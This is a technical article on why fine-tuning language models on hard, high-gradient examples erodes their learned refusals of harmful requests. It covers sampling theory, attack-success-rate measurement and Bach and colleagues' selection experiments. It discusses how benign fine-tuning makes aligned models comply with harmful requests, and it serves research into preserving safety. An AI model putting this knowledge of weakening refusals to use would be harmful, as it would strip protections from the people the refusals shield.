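# When emphasizing hard training examples erodes a model's earlier safety behaviors

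## Background: hard examples, safety behaviors and two conflicting pieces of advice

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general chatbot on discharge letters. Because training is expensive, engineers often try to get the same result from fewer examples by favoring hard ones, meaning those that the model currently predicts badly. Research on chatbots has since found that hard examples can also do the most to weaken behaviors that the model learned earlier, including its refusal of harmful requests. Some researchers therefore recommend favoring hard examples, while others recommend limiting their influence.

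### Loss, gradient and difficulty

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants. The loss on an example is high when the model assigns that answer a low probability. It is the negative natural logarithm of each answer token's probability, summed or averaged over the answer.

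Suppose a shop fine-tunes a chatbot to answer "How long can I keep an item before returning it?" with "You have 45 days", and each word is one token.

| Answer token | Probability the model gives it | Loss on the token |
|---|---|---|
| You | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| have | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 45 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| days | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The total loss is 4.58 and the average is 1.14, with the number 45 accounting for 85% of the total. If the shop allowed the more common 30 days, and the model gave "30" a probability of 0.5, the average would be 0.34. Difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as the example, and it changes during training. After a few passes over the data, "45" may be easy to predict. A high loss also doesn't show whether the shop has an unusual policy or someone mistyped the number.

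Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. For each parameter, calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter changes. The list of these rates is the gradient. Its length as a vector is the gradient norm, which Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, write for example *i* as

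G_i = ‖∇_θ L(x_i, y_i; θ₀)‖₂

where x_i is the prompt, y_i the wanted answer, L the loss and θ₀ the parameters before fine-tuning. In a toy model with three parameters and a gradient of (3, 0, −4), the norm is 5. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient by the norm times a small constant, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, this one example would move the toy model a distance of 0.05.

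Loss and gradient norm tend to rise together. At its output layer, the model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is that token's probability. This is −0.98 for "45" and only −0.05 for "days", so training on a token the model already predicts well hardly changes the parameters. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2018) argues that this output-layer gradient captures most of the variation in gradient norm between examples, because common ways of initializing and normalizing a network keep its internal activations at similar sizes. The paper still considers the loss a rather poor approximation of the norm.

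A hard example is one on which the current model has a high loss or a large gradient norm. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training rewards its successes, the term covers problems the model rarely solves.

### Why fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Language models usually learn to refuse harmful requests late in training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then post-train it on written examples of good answers and with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer. The result is an aligned model, one that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) write in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that most production systems still get their safety behavior from post-training,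 whose effects often reach only the first few tokens of a response. Sam and colleagues introduced refusals earlier, pretraining models of 1.7 billion parameters on text that included harmful requests paired with refusals, partly to make the refusals harder to erode later.

Fine-tuning for a particular task comes after all this, and its data typically contain neither harmful requests nor refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as a search for the change in parameters Δθ that minimizes

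Σ_i −log p(a_i | s_i, u_i; θ + Δθ)

Here s_i is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u_i the user's message and a_i the desired answer. Every term in the sum concerns an answer in the new dataset, so if an update also makes the model more likely to write malware on request, that change doesn't affect the sum and nothing in the training corrects it.

Qi and colleagues measured the consequences on two leading chat models of 2023. They fine-tuned each for one pass over benign data (data with no harmful content). The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which adds images. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

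| Model | Benign dataset | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ within a model because each dataset came with its own system prompt. For Llama 2, the researchers used the official learning rate and batch size, so careless settings do not explain the rise. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning succeeded more often than others. The researchers suggested two possible causes, forgetting and a tension between being helpful and being harmless, but did not decide between them.

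They also tried rehearsal, mixing refusals in with the Alpaca data. With 250 refusal examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo ended at 21.8% instead of 31.8%. Using 1,000 examples gave no further improvement, at 22.1%, and both results were well above the 5.5% the model started from.

Newer models drift too, even when fine-tuning changes few parameters. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W, LoRA at rank 16 trains a 4,096 by 16 matrix B and a 16 by 4,096 matrix A, and the model computes with W + BA. This reduces the number of trainable parameters for that matrix from 16.8 million to about 131,000.

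Seth and colleagues applied one pass of benign LoRA training to four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, in 16 combinations of model and subject. The model's average refusal rate over seven benchmarks fell in 15 of them. This loss of earlier safety behavior during later training is called safety drift, and its size varied widely. Math data lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while Dolly lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Code data changed the rate by only 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B but lowered it from 78.1% to 13.6% in Llama-3.2-3B. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise. The large ones are hard to dismiss, so the subject of the data is a poor guide to how much safety drift a given model will show.

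### Measuring safety drift

Most of the evidence on drift consists of attack success rates (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so lower is safer. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate is a strict version that counts only responses given the worst grade.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many tries the tester allows. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a common definition, in which a request counts as a success if any of up to K responses is judged harmful. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For the same model, a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries.

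The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge, which is usually another model. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with human labels on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier flagged 97% of the harmful responses, though about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models used as judges flagged between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. These errors may not cancel out when two systems are compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two equally safe systems have expected attack success rates of 0.46 and 0.60 only because the judge errs differently on each. Fine-tuning can change the style of a model's answers as well as their content, so a judge may also err differently on the same model before and after fine-tuning. A gap of a few points between two fine-tuned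 models is weak evidence that one is safer than the other.

Even when every response is judged correctly, attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure excessive refusal, so a model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous to compare two hardened models with similar ASRs. One refused 66% of the prompts and the other 99%, compared with 53% for the original model. A high refusal rate does not guarantee safety either. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) across 21 open models between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe responses to 11.7% of the toxic ones, while both figures were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

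General benchmarks can also miss the harm that matters in a particular deployment. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%. On adversarial prompts about fair lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero. The share of responses that cited attributes such as sex or religion as a justification rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

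KL divergence measures something else: how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's. For distributions P and Q,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence between two models' output distributions is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose an aligned model refuses a certain request 98% of the time before fine-tuning and 70% of the time after. Counting only refusal and compliance as outcomes, the divergence is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.70) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.30), or about 0.28. Swapping the two models gives 0.58, so the order matters.

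*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) defines off-target drift, D, as the divergence with the original model as the first argument, averaged over a set of prompts whose answers should stay the same. The probability of any chosen set of bad outputs can rise by at most √(D/2) on average. In the example, this limit is 0.37 and the actual rise is 0.28. A small divergence is therefore reassuring about harmful requests, but only if it was measured on harmful requests and not on, say, cooking questions. A large divergence is ambiguous, because it can also occur when a model has only learned to phrase its refusals differently.

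### The case for hard examples and the case against them

Katharopoulos and Fleuret gave the classic reason for favoring hard examples. After a few passes over the data, a network handles many of its training examples properly, but ordinary training keeps using computation on them. Focusing on the examples that would still change the parameters makes more progress in the same computing time. Their method, importance sampling, draws these examples more often and divides each one's update by its sampling probability, which keeps the average update the same and reduces noise. Other methods use biased selection, which favors hard examples without this correction and so changes the objective.

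This advice was developed mostly for image classifiers and other models that choose from a fixed list of labels, and it has not carried over well to language models. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five measures of difficulty on two models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, training on the hardest 1% to 75% of the data. Random subsets of the same size were consistently competitive and often better, though some difficulty measures did well on particular datasets. This is probably because the hardest examples came from a narrower part of the data. The more a subset's make-up differed from that of the full dataset, the lower the accuracy after training (correlations of −0.71 to −0.90). Harder data are therefore not necessarily better, even for someone who cares only about the new task.

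Some researchers advise holding back hard examples because fitting an answer to which the aligned or pretrained model assigns low probability requires a larger change in its behavior. Bach and colleagues recommend leaving out examples with large gradients because they found that these weakened safety more than examples with moderate gradients did. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, give more weight to examples on which the pretrained model's loss is low, with the aim of preserving general ability rather than refusals. They state that this reverses the reasoning of the papers on faster training, and they expected that focusing too much on easy examples would hurt performance on the new task.

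The two arguments are compatible because one concerns how quickly the model learns the new task and the other concerns how well it retains old behavior. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that progress on the current task constrains only part of an update. Two training sets can lower the new loss equally while changing the model quite differently in ways that matter for other behavior. They accept selecting data for immediate gain when nobody will update the model again or when the next task closely resembles the current one, but urge caution when future use is broad, uncertain or safety-critical.

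Neither rule is enough for the shop. The example containing "45" is hard because it contains the one fact the chatbot lacks, and if the shop filters it out, the chatbot will keep telling customers 30 days. But if the number is a typing error, favoring the example will reinforce the error in the model.

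## Why efficient training favors hard examples

The most direct way to lower the average loss on a dataset is to compute the gradient on every example, average the results and take one step. With a million examples, each step requires a million gradient computations. Stochastic gradient descent instead draws one example or a small batch at random and steps along its gradient. These steps are right on average, but any single step can point well away from the true average, and this noise slows training. In *Stochastic Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Zhao and Zhang (2014) showed that drawing each example in proportion to its gradient norm minimizes the noise. This result is the mathematical basis for favoring hard examples.

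### Deriving the best sampling probabilities

Let g_i be the gradient on example i, G_i its norm and N the number of examples. The full gradient is

ḡ = (1/N) Σ_i g_i

Suppose the training program draws example i with probability p_i instead of the uniform 1/N. To compensate, it divides the gradient by N p_i, so the step uses

g_i / (N p_i)

An example that comes up twice as often as under uniform sampling therefore counts half as much each time. The average over all possible draws is

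Σ_i p_i · g_i / (N p_i) = (1/N) Σ_i g_i = ḡ

The probabilities cancel. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, for any choice of probabilities that gives every example some chance of selection.

The choice does affect how widely the estimates scatter. Their variance, the expected squared distance from ḡ, is

(1/N²) Σ_i G_i² / p_i − ‖ḡ‖²

Only the first term, called the second moment, depends on the probabilities. Raising p_i slightly lowers that term at a rate proportional to G_i²/p_i². Because the probabilities must sum to 1, any increase for one example has to come from another. If the rate were higher for one example than for another, shifting some probability toward it would reduce the total. At the minimum all the rates are equal, so G_i/p_i is the same for every example and

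p_i = G_i / Σ_j G_j

With these probabilities, the second moment equals the square of the average norm. Under uniform sampling, it equals the average of the squared norms, which is never smaller. The reduction is large when a few examples have much larger gradients than the rest, and zero when all the norms are equal.

Katharopoulos and Fleuret connect this variance to the speed of training. They measure progress as the expected fall, in one step, of the squared distance between the parameters θ and their best values θ*. With learning rate η, it is

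2η (θ − θ*)·ḡ − η² ‖ḡ‖² − η² × variance

The first two terms are the same as for a step along the exact gradient, so sampling can improve only the third. Importance sampling therefore helps little when batches are already large enough to average out most of the noise.

### A worked example

Take three examples with gradient norms of 1.35, 3.89 and 16.77.

| Gradient norm | Best probability | Correction factor, 1/(N p_i) | Norm after correction |
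|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 0.06 | 5.43 | 7.34 |
| 3.89 | 0.18 | 1.89 | 7.34 |
| 16.77 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 7.34 |

The second moment falls from 99.4 under uniform sampling to 53.8 because, after the correction, every draw produces a gradient of the same length (last column). The hardest example now supplies about three steps in four, but each of those steps is less than half as long as before. The remaining variance comes entirely from differences in direction. If the three gradients are at right angles to one another, the variance falls from 66.3 to 20.7.

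The average update does not change. Under uniform sampling, the hardest example contributes an expected norm of 16.77/3, or 5.59, which is 76% of the total for the three examples. Under corrected sampling it contributes 0.76 × 0.44 × 16.77, which is again 5.59 before rounding. If the program draws examples with the same probabilities but leaves out the correction, the hardest example contributes 12.78 and its share rises to 94%. The easiest example's share drops from 6% to 0.6%. (These are shares of the summed norms. The actual movement of the parameters also depends on how far the gradients cancel.)

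Hard examples therefore dominate ordinary training already, corrected sampling leaves that dominance as it was, and uncorrected sampling increases it.

The ratio of the two second moments, 1.85 here, also appears in Zhao and Zhang's convergence guarantees, where it compares the leading error terms for the two kinds of sampling. They estimated this ratio for three datasets and trained simple linear classifiers on each. Importance sampling converged faster and gave lower test error on the datasets with ratios of 1.47 and 1.92, but the two methods performed about the same on the dataset with a ratio of 1.06.

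### Loss as a cheap substitute

The best sampling probabilities depend on the gradient norm of every example at the current parameters. Computing all these norms takes at least as much computation as the exact gradient that the method is supposed to avoid. Zhao and Zhang replaced each norm with a fixed upper bound. For a linear classifier, this bound depends mainly on the size of the input, but deep networks have no such simple bound.

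The loss is an obvious substitute for the gradient because it is faster to compute. It requires only a forward pass through the model, while the gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as long as the forward pass. Ordinary training already computes losses, so a program can store them and reuse them later.

Loshchilov and Hutter (2015), in *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, ranked examples by their latest known loss and made the probability of selection fall exponentially with rank. At the start of training, the top-ranked example was between a hundred and a hundred million times as likely to be selected as the bottom one, depending on the run. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this sped up two common optimizers about fivefold. The speedup fell to about threefold after they tuned the settings of both the standard and the modified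 versions. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the method beat drawing images at random but not the usual practice of shuffling the dataset and working through it.

Katharopoulos and Fleuret attributed the weakness of this substitute to hard examples. A small loss implies a small gradient, but among examples with large losses the two are only weakly related. Sampling by loss should therefore reduce the noise only late in training, when most losses are close to zero, and can increase it earlier. If a poor substitute gave the third example above a probability of only 0.1, that example alone would add 312 to the second moment, three times the total under uniform sampling. Sampling by loss slowed convergence in one of their experiments, in which a network read handwritten digits one pixel at a time.

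They used the gradient at the output layer instead, which also needs only a forward pass. For CIFAR images, their program scored 640 at a time, drew 128 of them in proportion to the scores and applied the correction. If a forward pass counts as one unit of work per image and a backward pass as two, this step takes 640 + 3 × 128 = 1,024 units, or 2.67 times the 384 units of an ordinary step. The extra work is sure to be worthwhile only if it reduces noise as much as a batch 2.67 times larger would. The ratio of second moments estimates this equivalent increase in batch size, so the three-example dataset's ratio of 1.85 would be too low. The program used uniform sampling whenever the ratio was too low, though in practice a threshold of 1.5 was enough for a gain.

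For equal training time, test error fell from 8.7% to 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 34% to 32% on the harder CIFAR-100. The gain was larger for fine-tuning an already trained image network to recognize 67 kinds of indoor scene, where error after half an hour was 28.1%, compared with 33.7% under uniform sampling. The researchers attribute this to the many examples that a pretrained network handles correctly almost from the start. Fine-tuning a language model also starts from a pretrained network, which helps explain why the idea appealed to people working on chatbots.

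### When selection changes the objective

Loshchilov and Hutter left out the correction on purpose, and validation accuracy got worse when they added it. The correction can make training unstable, because an easy example that hasn't been selected for a while may have developed a large gradient, which the correction multiplies by a large number. Without the correction, however, training no longer minimizes the average loss.

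Suppose the program draws examples in proportion to their losses L_i and uses their gradients unchanged. The expected step is then proportional to

Σ_i L_i g_i = gradient of ½ Σ_i L_i²

so training is minimizing the sum of squared losses. An example with a loss of 4 now counts sixteen times as much as one with a loss of 1, instead of four times as much. Other ways of favoring hard examples change the objective too.

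| Method | What training minimizes |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling with the correction | The average loss |
| Sampling by loss without the correction | The sum of squared losses |
| Top-k selection (train only on the k highest losses in a larger batch) | Roughly, the average of the highest losses |
| Hard-example mining (search for cases the model gets wrong and train on those) | The loss on the model's current mistakes |
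| Worst-case weighting (weights that rise with the loss) | The loss under an unfavorable mix of the examples |

Deleting easy examples before training is also a biased method. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) points out that selecting data amounts to reweighting it with some weights set to zero.

Developers can change the objective deliberately. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) presents an algorithm meant to improve performance on new data by minimizing a soft maximum of the losses, which depends mostly on the largest ones. A developer who cares about rare failures may reasonably prefer this objective to the average loss.

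From any given set of parameters, corrected sampling has the same expected gradient as ordinary fine-tuning. If hard examples weaken refusals, they do so under both methods, but the correction keeps those examples from getting extra weight in the expected gradient. Biased selection gives them extra weight at every step, which is why Sanyal and colleagues expect worst-case weighting in particular to encourage forgetting.

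The equivalence has limits in practice. A model that trains faster changes more in an hour, so it may also drift further in that time. Language-model training also commonly uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, and gradient clipping, which shrinks very large gradients. Both respond to noise in the gradient as well as to its average, so an unbiased gradient can still produce a biased step.

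### Wrong labels and outliers

An example can also be hard because its label is wrong, as with the mistyped number in the shop's data. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) switched 10% of the labels in several image datasets at random. Selecting images with the highest losses or gradient norms picked out far more wrong labels than uniform sampling did. Both rules also favored outliers. In a dataset where 80% of the images came from 20% of the categories, they selected more images from the rare categories than uniform sampling did, although those categories mattered little for test accuracy.

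Their alternative, reducible holdout loss selection (RHO-LOSS), separates examples that the model has yet to learn from those it cannot usefully learn. It first trains a small helper model on holdout data, a separate sample from the same source as the training data. It then scores each training example by

loss under the current model − loss under the helper model

and trains on the tenth of each large batch with the highest scores. An example that the model has already learned scores low because its current loss is low. A wrong label scores low because the helper cannot predict it either.

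For the shop's chatbot, the loss on "45" was 3.91. Suppose the holdout data contain other documents with the 45-day policy, and the helper gives "45" a probability of 0.6. The helper's loss is then 0.51 and the score is 3.40, so the example is worth training on. If "45" is a typing error and the policy in the other documents is 30 days, the helper might give "45" a probability of 0.01. The score would then be −0.70, and the program would skip the example. But a correct "45" also gets a low score if the policy doesn't appear in the holdout data.

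Mindermann and colleagues compared their method with shuffled data and with both versions of gradient-norm selection. The table gives the final test accuracy on some of their datasets. Clothing-1M consists of web images, many with unreliable labels. For the text datasets, they fine-tuned a small pretrained language model to judge sentiment (SST-2) and grammar (CoLA).

| Dataset | Shuffled data | Highest gradient norms, uncorrected | Gradient-norm sampling, corrected | RHO-LOSS |
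|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 64% | 70% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 55% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 50% | 4% | 48% | 60% |
| SST-2 | 90% | 91% | 89.7% | 92% |
| CoLA | 76% | 79% | 78% | 80% |

The uncorrected and corrected columns use the same measure of difficulty, but with 10% wrong labels, uncorrected selection reached 4% accuracy and corrected selection reached 48%. The correction prevents a collapse by keeping the average update unbiased, but final accuracy stays within two points of ordinary shuffling. Wrong labels cannot fully explain the poor results, since uncorrected selection did badly on CIFAR-100 even with the original labels. It did slightly better than shuffling on the two text datasets, so biased selection does not always harm performance on the new task.

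On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than shuffling, averaged over several kinds of network. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists three kinds of computation that the step count leaves out: training the helper, running it over the whole training set, and scoring each large batch. For one network on Clothing-1M, Mindermann and colleagues reported that RHO-LOSS reduced computation, including the helper's training, by a factor of 2.7.

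RHO-LOSS is a better guide to the new task than raw difficulty, but both terms in its score concern the new data, so it does not protect earlier behavior.

### How much data there is

Even when every label is right, the hardest examples are not always the best ones to keep. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analyzed data pruning, which means discarding part of a dataset before training. They began with a perceptron, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sign of that sum. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" perceptron tries to learn the teacher's rule from a subset of them. An input is harder when its margin, the distance to the boundary between the two classes, is smaller.

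The best subset depended on the number of examples per parameter. With abundant data, keeping the hardest examples beat keeping a random subset of the same size. With scarce data, keeping the hardest examples did worse than random, and keeping the easiest was better. Easy examples give a coarse outline of the rule. Hard examples locate the boundary precisely, but that helps only a student model that has already learned the outline. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained an image network on pruned versions of CIFAR-10.

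The theory assumes that the teacher never mislabels an example, which makes hard examples look more useful. Practical measures of difficulty are also less reliable than the theory's margin. When Sorscher and colleagues compared ten of them on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, most worked poorly and the best needed a lot of computation.

### Hard data in language-model fine-tuning

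In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on quantity in language models. They split each of three datasets into thirds by the length of the worked solutions and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter math model on each third. The scores are percentages on a math benchmark for the first two datasets and a general-knowledge benchmark for the third.

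| Dataset | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

Training on the hardest third of the examples never gave the best results. But when Liu and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the difficulty level that worked best rose as the amount increased. Removing the longest 10% of solutions from OpenR1-Math helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large.

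Liu and colleagues then used artificial arithmetic problems, whose difficulty they could set by the number of operations. Fine-tuning on fairly easy problems improved the model on easy tests and made it worse on hard ones. Fine-tuning on very hard problems with too little data lowered its scores at every difficulty level. The training loss had converged, so the model had fitted the hard examples without learning a rule that carried over to other problems. They describe the result as forgetting of earlier capabilities, which happened even though the new task was of the same kind as the old one.

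These results do not directly apply to examples that are hard because they have high loss or large gradients. A long solution may have low average loss because the model easily predicts most of its tokens.

Pandia and colleagues, who found random subsets hard to beat, then tested a method that ignores difficulty. They grouped the training examples by how the model represents them internally and took one from each group. On their three question-answering datasets, this did about as well as random selection. On Tülu 3, a much more varied mixture of instructions and answers, it beat every other method they tried when they kept only a small percentage of the data. This suggests that a developer who can train on only part of a varied dataset should first make sure the selection covers its range of examples.

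The older argument for hard examples is still in use. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that full-strength updates on answers the model has already mastered add noise and slow learning on those it hasn't. *GIFT* (2025) cites the gradient-norm result to support weighting tokens by the model's uncertainty about them, but describes the argument as motivation, not a rigorous proof. That caution is appropriate because the result concerns sampling probabilities paired with a correction, and doesn't justify multiplying an example's loss by its gradient norm, which changes the objective. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) keeps the correction and extends the theory to the post-training of language models, where some responses take much more computation than others, with a sampling rule that balances gradient size against computation. In reinforcement learning, *Hard Examples Are All You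 Need* (2025) reports that training on problems with low success rates beat training on easy ones by more than 30 percentage points in some configurations.

The efficiency literature therefore no longer supports a general preference for the hardest examples in supervised fine-tuning. Some newer methods instead rank data by how useful it is for a stated goal. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) chooses and weights examples so that their combined gradient matches the gradient on a validation set, a separate sample of the behavior the developer wants. Under this rule, a large gradient helps only if it contributes to the desired direction. But if the validation set contains only examples of the new task, the rule gives no weight to keeping the model's refusals.

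## What happened to safety when high-gradient examples were selected

Researchers who study data selection usually measure only performance on the new task, but Bach and colleagues also measured refusals. In experiments released in April 2026, they fine-tuned aligned models on sets of benign examples that differed in gradient norm. Training on the set with the largest gradients weakened refusals the most.

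### The selection experiment

The researchers used two open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the 15,000 instruction-answer pairs in Dolly. Before fine-tuning, they computed each example's gradient norm on the aligned model and chose three sets of 3,000 examples. The high-gradient set had the largest norms, the moderate-gradient set had the norms closest to the median, and the third set was a random sample. They trained a fresh copy of each model on each set for three passes with identical settings. They then gave every fine-tuned model the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark and used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to judge the responses.

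| Training examples | ASR, Qwen2.5-7B | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the aligned model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| High-gradient | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Moderate-gradient | 5.8% | 4.9% |

For Qwen, this means about 11 requests succeeded before fine-tuning, and 96, 66 and 30 succeeded after training on the three sets. Gaps this large are unlikely to come from the choice of test requests, but they could still depend on the random sample or the training run. Bach and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated runs for this experiment.

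Moderate examples weakened refusals too. The paper describes the increase as 1.5- to 2-fold, which is right for Llama, but Qwen's rate rose 2.8-fold.

### The VISAGE score

The researchers also measured how well each model's refusals survived random changes to its parameters. This test comes from *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which added random changes of increasing size to four open chat models. Small changes left the refusals intact, but beyond a certain size, the attack success rate rose almost in a single step. The paper uses the term "safety basin" for the region of parameter values in which a model still refuses.

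Their VISAGE score (short for volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation) summarizes this region in one number:

VISAGE = average of 100 − S(α), over all tested α with S(α) < 100

Here S(α) is the ASR, in percent, after a random parameter change of relative size α. In each layer, a change of size 0.5 is half as large as the parameters. Peng and colleagues tested changes up to that size in three random directions. Bach and colleagues used 100 directions and set the maximum size separately for each model, so their scores are comparable only within a model.

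| Training examples | VISAGE, Qwen2.5-7B | Share retained | VISAGE, Llama-3.1-8B | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | | 67.7 | |
| High-gradient | 48.8 | 62.2% | 48.9 | 72.2% |
| Random | 57.0 | 72.6% | 52.8 | 78.0% |
| Moderate-gradient | 65.5 | 83.4% | 59.3 | 87.6% |

The order is the same as for ASR, which makes the finding somewhat more credible. But the score is harder to interpret than its name suggests. Bach and colleagues describe it as the basin's volume, while Peng and colleagues call it an average depth and leave width to future work. The formula supports the second description because it leaves out every point where the ASR reaches 100%. Suppose one model has an ASR of 2% at every point tested, and another has 2% when unchanged and 100% everywhere else. Both score 98, although the second model's basin is far narrower. A plot of Qwen's ASR against the size of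 the change is better evidence of width, and it shows a narrow basin after training on high-gradient examples and a wide one after training on moderate examples.

A high score also doesn't mean that a model can withstand fine-tuning, which moves the parameters in a particular direction rather than a random one. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85.3 in Peng and colleagues' tests, yet training on ten harmful examples raised its ASR on AdvBench from 0.2% to 85.2%. Vicuna-7B, which scored 73.3, ended at 89.2%.

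### What the random set controls for

All three sets contained the same number of examples, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences between them. Compared with the random set, the high-gradient set raised ASR by 5.7 points on Qwen and 5.3 on Llama, while the moderate set lowered it by 6.9 and 4.9. For these two models and this dataset, choosing the examples with the largest gradients was worse for safety than choosing at random.

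Training on the random set, which was chosen without any preference for hard examples, also raised ASR, sixfold for Qwen and threefold for Llama. About 600 of the set's 3,000 examples would have come from the high-gradient fifth, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage those 600 did.

The control does not show why the high-gradient set did more harm. Its answers were much shorter than those in the moderate set, and the researchers did not match the sets for length or type of instruction. They also trained each model for the same number of steps, so examples with larger gradients may have moved the model further from its starting point. Clipping large gradients helped only a little in a separate test, so the size of the steps is probably not the whole explanation.

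In the abstract of the July 2026 version, Bach and colleagues say that high-gradient examples activate a force that pulls the model back toward its pretrained behavior. Their measurements of output probabilities are consistent with this explanation, but comparing high-gradient examples with random ones cannot establish it.

It is also unclear what a developer would gain in exchange for the extra drift. The paper calls high-gradient selection the worst choice for both safety and task performance, but none of its tables gives a task score for the high-gradient set. The experiment also tested only biased selection, not importance sampling.

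### Low-gradient examples

If examples with large gradients are harmful, those with the smallest gradients should be the safest. Bach and colleagues tested this on three models, including the smaller Qwen3-4B, by comparing the fifth of examples with the lowest gradient norms to those with moderate norms. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that people often answer with misconceptions, and the task score is average accuracy on the subjects in the training data.

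| Model | Gradient norms | ASR | TruthfulQA | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Low | 8.4% | 50.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Moderate | 10.2% | 42.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low | 13.3% | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate | 18.3% | 41.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Low | 3.0% | 48.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Moderate | 6.0% | 42.8 | 58.1 |

Training on low-gradient examples produced safer models in every case but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The researchers recommend moderate examples as the default and low-gradient ones where safety is critical. Low-gradient examples also raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.0 to 7.7 points, so some developers would reasonably choose them for ordinary uses too.

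Bach and colleagues combined two experiments to conclude that drift rises steadily with gradient size. The high, random and moderate sets came from training on Dolly alone, but the moderate results in this comparison are identical to the averages from a sequence of four tasks. No published comparison tests low, moderate and high gradients under the same conditions.

### From the finding to a training method

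For the four-task sequence, the researchers built the preference for moderate gradients into training itself. For each batch, their program carries out these steps:

1. Compute the loss on every example with the current model.
2. Keep the examples whose loss is within one standard deviation of the batch average.
3. Compute the gradient norm of each remaining example.
4. Find the median of these norms.
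5. Train on the examples closest to the median, taking 20% of the original batch.

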